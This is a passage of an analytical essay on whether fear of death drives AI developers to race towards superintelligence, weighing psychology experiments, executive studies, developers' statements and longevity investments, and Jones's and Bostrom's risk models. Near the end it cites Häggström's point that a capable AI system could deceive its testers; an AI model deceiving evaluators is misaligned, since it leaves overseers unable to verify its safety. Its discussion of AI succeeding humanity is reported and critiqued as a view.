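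In experiments, reminders of death often affect people's attitudes only after a delay. The theory's researchers explained this by proposing that people first suppress thoughts of death, which then return more strongly. But Rife and colleagues found that students who did the puzzle immediately gave more death-related answers than those who first read an article about a hotel. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* points out that researchers added the idea of suppression after seeing their results, and warns that ignoring the contradiction "trends toward degenerative science".

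Experiments that measure physical behaviour are less common, and their results conflict too. *When You Become a Superman* reported that men exerted more force after being shown death-related stimuli too briefly to notice. But in *Subliminal mortality salience does not increase physical strength output*, Bartenschlager and Jansen (2023) flashed the word "death" or "pain" at 160 sports students for 28.5 milliseconds and found no difference in grip strength.

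None of this refutes Becker. Everyone in the dental-pain group also knows that they will die, and according to the theory they have been defending themselves against that knowledge since childhood. The experiments compare people who know they will die with people who know it and have just been reminded. If the reminder has no effect, the lifelong fear may still be powerful, or it may not exist. An experimenter cannot create a group of adults who don't know about death, so the removal test is especially hard to apply here.

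### Chief executives after a death on the board

Students rating essays are very different from executives deciding how fast to build a dangerous technology. More relevant evidence comes from business researchers, who have studied how chief executives behave after one of their company's directors dies. Executives don't choose when this happens, and a colleague's death is a much stronger reminder of mortality than a writing task.

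Chen, Crossland and Huang (2019), in *That Could Have Been Me*, studied 89 chief executives of large listed companies where a director had died between 1990 and 2013. After the death, their companies did more corporate social responsibility, meaning activities meant to benefit society rather than just shareholders. *When a Colleague Dies, CEOs Change How They Lead* (Chen, 2019) reports that the executives also gave up seats on other companies' boards and took more on the boards of non-profit organisations. Chen, Crossland and Huang also found signs that the new generosity favoured groups to which the executives belonged.

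A colleague's death also seems to make executives less keen to expand their companies. In *Independent director death and CEO acquisitiveness*, Shi, Hoskisson and Zhang found that chief executives of large American companies bought fewer businesses, especially large ones, after an independent director died. The companies might have missed the director's advice and contacts, so the researchers also looked at chief executives who sat on another company's board where a director had died. These chief executives also made fewer acquisitions, even though their own companies had not lost a director.

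Shi and colleagues explain the result with a different theory, posttraumatic growth, in which awareness of death leads people to reconsider their priorities and care less about external rewards such as wealth and status. If they are right, thinking about death weakened two of the motives that might keep an AI company racing.

Both studies infer what executives were thinking from what their companies did. Grief, or extra work on a depleted board, could also make someone put off a large acquisition. Most of these companies were not racing to build one decisive technology, and an executive who can postpone buying a competitor may feel unable to postpone a new AI model. Still, these are real decisions by powerful people, and they point towards more care for others and less expansion.

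A third study, *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving* (Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau, 2017), compared companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, according to whether their chief executives had lived through natural disasters as children. Chief executives who had experienced fatal disasters without extreme consequences ran more aggressive companies, as measured by debt, cash reserves and acquisitions, while those who had experienced disasters with extreme consequences ran more cautious ones.

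The University of Oregon's *Building the Risk-Loving CEO* describes the mild disasters as those that killed no more than one person and caused less than $10,000 of damage. A child who lives through one may learn that disasters are usually survivable, which need not involve fear of death. Boards also choose chief executives, so a company that already wanted to take risks may have picked a bold one. The contrast between mild and severe disasters is more relevant to whether AI developers underestimate danger than to whether they are acting out of fear of death.

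### A theory that fits every outcome

A supporter of terror management theory could explain all of these findings by saying that charitable work leaves a legacy, that an executive who stops buying companies has turned to something the culture values more, and that one who takes bold risks is denying that anything can hurt them. If executives had instead bought more companies after a colleague's death, the supporter could have said that they were building a large company that would outlast them.

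Researchers show the same flexibility when they interpret new events and failed predictions. Pyszczynski, Lockett and colleagues (2020), in *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, argued that fear of death influenced both people who considered the virus a major threat and those who dismissed it as a minor inconvenience. That may be true, since the theory allows for unconscious fear, but it means that no attitude to the virus could count against the theory. When Otsubo and Yamaguchi (2023), in *No significant effect of mortality salience on unconscious ethnic bias*, found no effect among 895 Japanese adults, they saw support for the idea that East Asians do not respond to reminders of death by defending their worldviews. But the theory starts from a fear that all humans are supposed to share, so an exception for a large part of humanity is a major concession.

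Terror management theory could explain a founder's rush to build AGI as an attempt to gain symbolic immortality. It could also explain a founder who slows down to protect humanity and be remembered for saving the world, or a researcher who resigns in protest and becomes famous for it. Because the theory can explain both haste and caution as defences against death, it predicts neither, so the fact that developers hurry is not evidence for it.

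Researchers can make the theory testable by specifying in advance which behaviour a reminder of death will strengthen. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, reviewed experiments testing whether people who have thought about death follow whichever social norm is on their minds. If they do, thinking about death should make people hurry at a company where everyone admires speed and take more care at one where everyone admires caution. The 64 published effects averaged 0.34 standard deviations. After correction for selective publication, the estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15, and Schindler and colleagues called for larger studies with predictions registered in advance.

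Even if those studies succeeded, they would show that a company's norms determine how fear of death affects its developers, so the same fear would speed up one laboratory and slow down another. This fear could drive the race only if it pushed developers more strongly towards haste than towards care, but the executives who lost a colleague became more cautious.

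## What have AI developers said and done about their own mortality?

Experiments on students and studies of bereaved executives provide only indirect evidence about what motivates the people who build AI. Several of those people have talked publicly about death and ageing, and some have spent a lot of money trying to address them. An executive who admits to hoping for immortality can expect ridicule, so the admission is better evidence of motive than a promise that AI will cure cancer, which also advertises AI. Spending is usually better evidence than public statements, and stories from friends and former colleagues are weaker than either.

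### Kurzweil and his father

The mortality hypothesis fits Ray Kurzweil better than anyone else in the field. Kurzweil is an inventor whose books popularised the idea that machines would soon surpass human intelligence. His father died of heart disease in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. In the 2009 documentary *Transcendent Man*, Kurzweil calls death a tragedy that he doesn't accept. He has kept boxes of his father's papers in the hope that AI can one day use them to recreate his father, and in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he describes a chatbot built from his father's writings. He takes many supplements and has arranged for a cryonics organisation to freeze his body if he dies before medicine can save him.

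Kurzweil has said all this himself and has acted on it for decades, but he has never led any of the companies now racing. He joined Google in 2012, and the company would hardly slow down if he lost interest in immortality. He may have had more influence through his readers, some of whom went on to build AI, but it is hard to say how many shared his feelings about death as well as his expectations about computers.

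### What Altman paid for and what he says he wants

In 2018, Altman paid $10,000 to join the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that proposed to preserve people's brains. Nectome would put a terminally ill customer under anaesthetic and connect them to a heart-lung machine, which would pump embalming chemicals into the brain. This would kill the customer but might preserve the connections between brain cells well enough for scientists in the far future to simulate the person on a computer. MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”* reports that 25 people had joined the list. Altman told the magazine, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud."

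Altman's deposit with Nectome is the most direct evidence that any head of a leading AI company has hoped to survive his own death. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the deposit was refundable and Altman was then president of Y Combinator, which had invested in Nectome and stood to gain if the start-up could show that it had customers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks did not share Altman's confidence, and wrote that Nectome had no clue how to carry out the later steps. The MIT Media Lab soon ended its contract with the company, according to *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018).

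In 2021, Altman put a much larger sum, $180 million, into Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to healthy human life. Retro announced the money in 2022 without saying whose it was. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2023) revealed that Altman had supplied all of it, and ranked it among the largest sums any individual had put into a longevity start-up. The absence of his name from the 2022 announcement suggests that he wasn't seeking publicity.

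But Altman also put $375 million into Helion Energy, which is trying to generate power from nuclear fusion. He said that this and his $180 million investment in Retro Biosciences had taken "all my liquid net worth" (Prakash, 2023, *The tech mogul who gave the world ChatGPT is investing $180 million*). So about a third of the money went into ageing and the rest into energy. In January 2025, Retro was trying to raise $1 billion more, some of it from Altman (Fortune, 2025). In 2026, Retro announced the first part of a new round, led by the investor 4P Capital, at a valuation of $1.8 billion before the new money (Retro Biosciences, 2026, *Next Phase*). The announcement doesn't mention Altman.

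Altman's public statements are more modest than his investments might suggest. Gizmodo wrote in 2023 that he was interested in living forever, or at least for longer than researchers think possible. In Business Insider's *Inside OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's fixation on death and the apocalypse* (2023), Altman called the idea that he wanted to live forever a "caricature" and said he wanted to give people another ten healthy years. In October 2025 he told an interviewer that "forever seems like a long time" and that progress requires death and new people, according to Windows Central's *Forever seems like a long time*.

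Altman said the most about his own mortality in an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, CNN's *OpenAI's Sam Altman trusts AI will treat most diseases by 2035* (2026). He said Retro's treatments might not make anyone live longer, only keep them healthy until nearer the end. He hoped to die quickly, when very old. He had also become very sceptical of uploading his brain, because somebody might mistreat him in a simulation for eternity. But when Swisher asked whether he had become interested in longevity because he wanted to live longer or because of science fiction, he answered, "I think kind of all of the above."

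Altman may have changed his mind about uploading between 2018 and 2025, or he may have become more careful about what he said because by then he ran one of the most closely watched companies in the world. But his on-the-record remark to a reporter about the cloud suggests that the taboo the LessWrong author described was not very strong in his circle.

Business Insider cites an unnamed investor, a friend of Altman's, who said that Altman's urgency about delaying death grew after his father died in 2018. Altman himself said only that anyone who loses a father young will wish for more time with him. The friend may be right, and Altman invested in Retro three years after the death. But he helped found OpenAI in 2015, so his father's death cannot explain why he started building AI.

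Altman has also taken unusual care to avoid an early death. In 2016 he described keeping guns, antibiotics, gas masks and a refuge on the Californian coast in case of nuclear war or a lethal synthetic virus. Early in the Covid pandemic he disinfected his vegetables until his partner complained about the smell. That kind of fear ought to make him wary of AI, which he had described in 2015 as a greater threat to humanity's existence than an engineered virus. If fear of death makes him hurry, it must be specifically a fear of ageing, and he must think AI offers enough protection against it to outweigh the added danger.

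### Amodei and a cure that came too late

Amodei's father, Riccardo, died in 2006 after a long struggle with a rare illness. The illness killed half its patients at the time, but within about four years a new treatment allowed doctors to cure 95% of them. According to a Big Technology (2025) profile based on more than two dozen interviews, Amodei was studying theoretical physics at Princeton and moved to biology after his father's death. He studied the retina, then looked for signs of spreading cancer in the proteins around tumours, and came to think biology was too complicated for human researchers to understand unaided. AI seemed to him the only technology that could "bridge that gap". He joined the AI laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu in November 2014.

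This is better evidence than a story about a friend's state of mind, because Amodei changed his career twice in ways that match his explanation. It also partly explains why someone would enter the field at all, which competition between companies could not do. Jade Wang, a former partner of Amodei's, told Big Technology that his father's death had shaped his life ever since.

But Amodei's story is about a parent's death, and someone who has watched a parent die just before the cure arrived may hurry to spare other families the same loss without particularly fearing his own death. The mortality hypothesis is about developers who risk other people's lives to save their own, and the story doesn't show that Amodei is one of them. He also told it while rejecting the charge that he was a "doomer" who wanted to slow AI down, which gave him a reason to stress how much he wanted progress. Fortune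 (2025) reports from the same conversation that the death taught him "the urgency of solving the relevant problems".

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He expects it to prevent or cure most diseases and perhaps to double the human lifespan to 150. He bases the lifespan estimate partly on extrapolating the twentieth century's rise in life expectancy, from about 40 to about 75, and partly on drugs that already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%. He suggests that once people live to 150, medicine might improve fast enough for most people alive today to live as long as they want, though he says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible.

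Amodei was born in 1983, so he would benefit if this happened on his timetable. In the essay he focuses on his friends' children rather than himself, and hopes they will think of all disease as people now think of scurvy.

### Hassabis and Musk

Hassabis has a similar public aim and has done more than most to pursue it. He shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and founded a separate company, Isomorphic Labs, to design drugs with AI. In 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help to end all disease within about ten years. His years of work support this stated aim, but it concerns disease, and wanting to cure a disease such as cancer is too common to reveal much about how a person feels about dying of old age.

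Musk's views are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. He is confident that people will live longer, but Fortune (2026) reports that he has long been uneasy about what much longer lives would do to society and that, unlike some other billionaires, he has not put a fortune into longevity. He once said he would "prefer to be dead" than live to 100 with dementia or as a burden. Yet he founded an AI company and has pushed it as hard as anyone in the industry. At least one leading competitor therefore seems able to race without much wish for a longer life.

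### Comparing the sums

In 2013, Google set up Calico, the first large company devoted to ageing. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) credits its funding to Google co-founder Larry Page. *Time* magazine asked on its cover whether Google could solve death. Altos Labs followed in 2022 with $3 billion from investors who reportedly included Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. Far less money has gone into the fight against ageing than into AI, although National Geographic describes the whole effort as approaching the scale of AI.

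| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Altman's investment in Retro, 2021 | $0.18 billion |
| Altos Labs' starting capital, 2022 | $3 billion |
| Microsoft's total investment in OpenAI, as of January 2023 | $13 billion |
| Investment in Anthropic by mid-2025 | nearly $20 billion |
| OpenAI's spending in the third quarter of 2026 | about $21 billion |
| Anthropic's spending commitments, November 2026 | about $895 billion |

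At that rate, OpenAI spends as much in about 19 hours as Altman invested in Retro in total. This might suggest that the heads of AI companies care far more about AI than about living longer.

The comparison can't support that conclusion, because AI developers may regard AI as the fastest way to live longer. If Amodei is right that AI could do a century's work in biology in a decade, then a data centre is a better investment in longevity than a laboratory that experiments on mice. Altman told CNN that biology may need more brainpower than humans have, and that using AI in a project with Retro had pushed the research years ahead. Medical research also can't absorb money as quickly as AI can. Amodei points out that people age over decades, so testing whether a drug slows ageing takes a very long time.

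Most of the money in the table isn't the developers' own, either. Microsoft invested in OpenAI because it expected a return and feared Google, regardless of how Altman felt about aging. The comparison reverses for Altman's personal fortune, since he had invested heavily in Retro but, by his own account, owned no equity in OpenAI.

How the companies use their AI might be more revealing than how much they spend on it. A developer who wanted AI mainly to defeat ageing would have a reason to apply it to biology early, as Hassabis did with AlphaFold. When Swisher asked Altman how many people at OpenAI worked on health research, he said he didn't know how many worked on health in ChatGPT, and that health was only one of OpenAI's goals. This is weak evidence that longevity isn't his main reason for building AI, because someone who expects superintelligence within a few years might reasonably build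 that first and leave the biology to it.

### "They'll die either way"

The most striking evidence for the mortality hypothesis comes from unrecorded conversations. In November 2025, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology read out a friend's account of interviewing people at the very top of the AI companies on the podcast episode The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025). When the friend pressed them on why they were building AI, they fell back on three claims: that nobody could stop it, that digital life would inevitably replace biological life, and that this would be good anyway.

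The friend thought the developers' underlying motive was an emotional desire to meet a being more intelligent than any they had met, along with a half-religious feeling that they would somehow be part of it. The friend said they found it thrilling to start a fire and, because "they feel they'll die either way," would rather light it and see what happens.

Steven Bartlett, the podcast's host, said this perfectly described the private conversations he had heard about, but his information was usually secondhand too, from people who had met the executives. Harris heard the account from an unnamed friend who was summarising many conversations with unnamed executives, so it is impossible to know whether any one executive said all of it or how many said any of it. Harris also campaigns against these companies' behaviour, and a chilling version of their motives helps his case.

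Even if the friend reported the executives accurately, the sentence about dying is ambiguous. It could mean that old age will kill them if AI doesn't, as the LessWrong author had in mind, or equally that AI will kill them whoever builds it. The second reading would fit the claim that nobody can stop AI, and would have nothing to do with ageing. Harris seems to treat the hope of a longer life as a further point, since he goes on to say that some executives think a successful AI could reverse ageing and let them live forever.

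He also reports that a co-founder of one of the most powerful companies was asked about a gamble with a 20% chance that everybody dies and an 80% chance of utopia. The co-founder said he would "clearly accelerate". Bartlett had heard almost the same words from a friend, about the founder of what may be the largest AI company. Both accounts may well come from the same conversation, so the second may not confirm the first. Utopia could mean abundance, glory or an end to poverty as easily as it could mean not dying.

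In other parts of the interview, Bartlett and Harris point to competition. Bartlett says a billionaire friend knows people running AI companies, some of whom put the chance of disaster well above 5% but feel caught in a race they can't risk losing. Harris, as he does elsewhere, puts most weight on the race for dominance. The interview as a whole suggests that executives pressed in private give a mixture of reasons, and that death is one of them but far from the main one.

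### Developers who would accept a successor

Some of what Harris's friend heard was successionism, the view that AI would be a welcome successor to humanity. A founder who wants money or fame has to discount the risk of extinction or hope to avoid it, but a founder who holds this view doesn't have to do either.

The best-known example comes from second-hand accounts of Larry Page's views. Musk has often described an argument in which he worried that AI might wipe out humanity and Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring his own kind. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark, a physicist who has campaigned for AI safety, describes hearing such an argument. According to Tegmark, Page held that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Both Musk and Tegmark disagreed with Page and may have made his position sound starker than it was.

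Richard Sutton won computing's highest prize for helping to found reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by reward. In a 2023 talk titled "AI Succession", he said that AI would probably take over from humanity and that people should plan for this rather than resist it.

Successionism is hard to reconcile with a fear of personal death, because people who are desperate to go on living have no obvious reason to welcome a successor that might leave no room for them. But Page also funded Calico, so whatever he feels about death, he has backed both longer human lives and machines that might replace humans. Someone could fear death and still welcome a successor if they felt, as Harris's friend described, that they would somehow be part of the new intelligence, through uploading or in some vaguer way. Symbolic immortality is another possible explanation, though a flexible one. Harris suggests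 that a developer whose AI killed everyone could still take pride in having created humanity's replacement.

The race may not depend much on successionists. Page gave up running Google's parent company in 2019, three years before ChatGPT made the competition much fiercer, though he kept a large share of the shareholder votes. Sutton is a scientist whose methods AI developers widely use, but he does not decide how fast any of the leading companies moves. Altman seems to reject the view. He told Swisher that he thinks of AI as a tool that acts on a person's instructions, and that he would not want to merge with one because "I like my body. I like the world."

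### Is a shared ideology behind it?

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that a family of related ideologies motivates the pursuit of AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, including ageing and death. Followers of several of the other ideologies look forward to superintelligence, or to a vast population spread across the galaxy. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that its followers have built dangerous and unaccountable systems in pursuit of a utopia that few other people asked for.

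DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their earliest investors, through the Singularity Summit, a conference Kurzweil had helped start. Thiel had already given millions to a longevity research foundation in 2006. When AGI looked decades away and had no prospect of revenue, people who believed in the singularity or in life extension were among the few who would fund it. Ideology may therefore partly explain why anybody started building it, which competition does not.

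Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who is himself a transhumanist, replied to an earlier version of the thesis that it resembles a conspiracy theory, because it lumps together movements that disagree with each other and treats shared acquaintances as proof of a shared plan. A transhumanist who longs to escape death might want AGI as soon as possible, while a longtermist, who gives great weight to all the people who could live in the future, has a strong reason to go slowly and avoid extinction. Effective altruists and rationalists include many of the race's most vocal critics as well as some of its founders, so belonging to one of these movements doesn't tell us whether a person will speed up AGI development or slow it down. The thesis also explains little about the companies' later behaviour, since Microsoft's executives wrote to each other about Google and IBM rather than any theory of the cosmos.

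For *On Not Dying* (2020), the anthropologist Abou Farman spent time with Americans who had signed up for cryonics or expected technology to defeat ageing. He argues that their hopes grew out of a secular culture in which science has undermined belief in an afterlife while encouraging the belief that it can solve any problem. His book is good evidence that people can sincerely organise their lives around not dying, and will say so when asked. But Farman sought these people out because they held this hope, so his work can't show how common it is among people who train AI models.

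### The people nobody asked

Selection bias affects this whole record. Journalists writing profiles look for a formative loss, and they rarely mention that an executive's parents are both in good health. Kurzweil, Amodei and Altman each lost a father before the age of 35, but that may be weaker evidence of a pattern than it seems.

Many rich technologists who aren't involved in AGI are also interested in defeating ageing. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, helped found the longevity company NewLimit. Bryan Johnson, another technology executive, spent more than $2 million on treatments to make himself look 18 again. If technologists outside AGI are as keen to live longer as those who build AI, that wish can't by itself explain why some technologists build AI.

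Curing disease is an even more popular goal. Nearly everybody shares it, including the campaigners who want to stop the race, so its appearance in Amodei's essays or Hassabis's interviews does little to set them apart. The people discussed here are also just a few of the most famous in a field where more than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* alone. Nobody has counted how many of those employees, or of their colleagues who didn't sign, have never mentioned their own death as a reason for doing the work.

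## Would a person who wants to live longer have reason to hurry?

Suppose a developer privately hopes to live for centuries and sees superintelligence, despite its dangers, as the best chance of doing so. Whether hurrying makes sense depends on how large the risks are and how much life there is to gain. An economist and a philosopher have modeled this gamble in detail. Neither was trying to explain why AI companies race, but their models help show whether the conscious version of the mortality hypothesis would make sense as a plan.

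### Why extra years count for more than extra money

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how high a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for what AI might bring. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford, and a journal published the paper in 2024. In his fuller model, consumption per person grows by 2% a year without AI, and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-off probability δ that everybody dies when society adopts it. If U is people's total well-being over time, with later years counting for less, adopting AI is worthwhile when

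(1 − δ) × U(with AI) > U(without AI).

The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

The result depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called risk aversion. When risk aversion is 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c in Jones's formula, where c is consumption as a multiple of the average American's today, and death counts as 0. (Jones chose the 7 to match estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what they consume in a year.) A year of life at today's average consumption is then worth 6, and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7. However rich AI makes people, it can raise the value of a year of life by at most a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to 0.

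| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk for 10% growth | For infinite consumption at once | For 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column is so much higher for cautious people because mortality and extinction risk are, in Jones's phrase, "in the same units". A person loses the same thing whether they die of cancer or because of AI, so a lower chance of one can directly offset a higher chance of the other. If a person has a 1% chance of dying each year and counts each later year 1% less than the one before, their future is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years at today's value. Halving mortality raises that to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − δ) × 67 is more than 50, where δ is the extinction risk, so the risk must be below 25%. Faster growth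 adds only a few percentage points to that limit.

In Jones's formulas, more money adds little for rich people. Someone who consumes 100 times as much as the average American already gets a utility of 6.99 from each year, out of a maximum of 7. The formulas imply that this person should accept a risk of only about 0.07% for infinite wealth, but about 25% for halving their yearly chance of dying. If the heads of AI companies are this cautious, a longer life might make a large gamble reasonable for them even though more money can't.

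AI founders may be less cautious than most people. For someone with a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last. Jones found that, in a simpler model where AI adds 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction for every year it runs, people with this level of risk aversion should run it for 40 years. Their consumption would rise 55-fold, and they would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. In slides for a later talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) suggests that entrepreneurs may be "not very risk averse". So a founder with an unusual appetite for risk could take a large gamble for money alone. But even this founder should refuse to run the AI if the chance of extinction were 2% a year instead of 1%.

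### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped devise the Armstrong model of the race and spent much of his career warning about extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects to the comparison critics often make between AI development and Russian roulette, because giving up superintelligence would not make people safe in the way that putting down the gun makes a player safe. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The surgery might kill the patient today, but without it, the small daily risk of death adds up until it is fatal.

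His simplest calculation starts from the average person alive now, who has about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the risk that launching kills everyone, launching immediately gives a longer expected life than never launching when

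(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The 1,400 years are an assumption, not a medical forecast. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reports a similar figure from Bostrom and calls it theoretical.

Bostrom's rule identifies only when launching would raise life expectancy. He does not say that the world should accept a 97% risk, and he states that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. He also takes a person-affecting view, which here counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations for later work. But he writes in the abstract that, on this view, "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting".

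The threshold is much lower if the medical advances are more modest. If success added 20 years of life instead of more than a thousand, the same person would gain only if the risk was below 33%. If it added ten healthy years, which is all Altman says he wants to give people, the threshold would be 20%. If it added 20 years and also made life twice as good as it is today, the threshold would rise to 67%.

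The threshold also falls if people care less about the distant future. Suppose a person's yearly chance of death would drop from m₀ to m₁, and the person discounts future years at a rate ρ. The highest risk worth taking is then 1 − (m₁ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ). Bostrom gets 97% by setting ρ to zero, and 44% by setting it to 3%, which he treats as a medium rate. Jones's 25% comes from the same formula with a discount rate of 1% and a much smaller medical improvement, so the two models differ less than these figures suggest.

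People may also value each extra century less than the last. Bostrom grants that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He allows for this in later versions of his model, but the values he chooses still make 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40, compared with 35 times if every year counted equally. Someone with those preferences would refuse the coin flip but, if they did not discount the future, would still accept up to a 93% risk of immediate death for a chance to live 1,400 more years instead of 40.

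He also rejects the view that 70 years or so is a full life and further years add little. He argues that old age looks unattractive partly because of illness and loneliness, and that rejuvenated people would suffer less from both. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but weak evidence of whether they would risk everybody's life for another thousand years.

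### How long to wait

Besides launching AI today or never, developers could wait until it is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added this option to Jones's model of the economic benefits. In most of his cases, a six-month pause that cut the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% did more harm than good because it delayed growth. Longer pauses could be worthwhile if safety improved quickly. In 2025, Houlden corrected an error in his code and found more cases in which a pause would be worthwhile.

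Bostrom uses a timing model to ask whether people who want longer lives should hurry to launch AI. In the model, safety research cuts the risk of a disastrous launch by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5% of people die each year of other causes. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth annually, waiting one year lowers it by about 5 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the wait lowers the share of people who survive by about 1.25 points. Waiting is therefore worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 19%, after which further delay loses more life than it saves.

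If p₀ is the starting risk and r is the continuous rate at which it falls, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. It produces these delays when people don't discount the future:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 10% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 90% | Risk left after the best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 26 years | 69% |
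| 10% | Launch now | 9 years | 15 years | 19% |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.7 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1 year | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Delays are longest when safety improves at a moderate rate or when the starting risk is very high. If safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. Discounting the future at 3% lengthens the nine-year delay to about 11 years.

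But the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. The model assumes 2.5%, or about 200 million. It uses a constant death rate that gives people an average of 40 more years, but most people alive now are unlikely to die in the next few years. In the first year of a delay, fewer than a third as many people would therefore die as the model assumes. The difference shrinks over longer delays because the people waiting get older, but the best delays should still be longer than those in the table.

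Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study AGI itself rather than only its predecessors. He predicts a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, before the work becomes harder again. He therefore thinks a pause at that stage would achieve much more than an equally long pause now. In many of his scenarios, the best course is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means speeding up development and then holding back the finished system for some months or a few years.

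This part of his analysis comes closest to supporting a race to build AGI, and it rests on a guess about how much researchers will learn from the finished system. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, is much less hopeful about such tests, because no finite set of them can cover every situation a system will meet, and a sufficiently capable system could deceive its testers. If Häggström is right, the rapid progress may never come, or may only appear to have come.

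The developers must also be able to stop. Bostrom thinks a pause works best when the leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions, but he says the present lead is a few months at most and it is unclear who has it. So a person who followed his advice would want to reach AGI quickly, but also to have enough of a lead, or enough trust between companies, to wait before using it, which is difficult in a close race.

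### What difference age makes

Old people have fewer years of life to lose and less time to wait. The thresholds below use Bostrom's simple rule. The delays use his timing model, assuming a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

| | 50 years left | 15 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Highest worthwhile risk if success adds 20 years | 29% | 57% |
| Highest worthwhile risk if success brings 1,400 years | 96% | 99% |
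| Best delay if success brings 1,400 years | 11 years | 2.5 years |
| Risk left after that delay | 15% | 38% |

If AI can add only 20 years to a person's life, an old person can reasonably accept about twice as much risk as a young one. If it can give them 1,400 years, both have so much to gain that age hardly affects how much risk they can accept. They would still disagree about when to launch it, because the older person may die before a safer launch is possible.

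These figures also exaggerate the young person's impatience, because someone with 50 years left has much less than a 2% chance of dying this year. Bostrom puts the yearly death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries at 0.05 to 0.08%. For such a person, waiting ten years would add less than a 1% chance of dying and cut the risk of a disastrous launch from 50% to about 17%.

Dario Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, is in his early forties, and a wealthy person of that age is very unlikely to die in any given year. Bostrom says that people who are comfortable and secure should generally prefer a later launch of superintelligence than people who are old, sick or poor. In a footnote, he worries that superintelligence might never arrive if the people in charge are always young and healthy, since such people would do best to wait for decades.

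A longer life may be the most valuable thing AI could offer a rich, middle-aged founder, but the founder has several decades in which to get it. The wish to live longer is therefore a strong reason to want superintelligence within that time but only a weak reason to want it this year, which is a serious problem for the mortality hypothesis. The wish becomes urgent for a founder who is ill, expects to die young, or thinks the opportunity will disappear.

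One version of that last fear appeared on LessWrong on 30 November 2026. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that investment is driving AI progress and that a pause would probably frighten investors away for a long time. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because "if no one builds it, everyone dies". Bostrom also lists a temporary pause becoming a permanent ban among the ways a pause could go wrong. But if development restarted after a long gap, many people would still be alive to benefit, so the argument for haste holds only if the pause lasts for most of a lifetime.

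### Whose lives, and whose choice?

Häggström begins his 2025 paper with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. Unlike the driver, the heads of AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they are risking.

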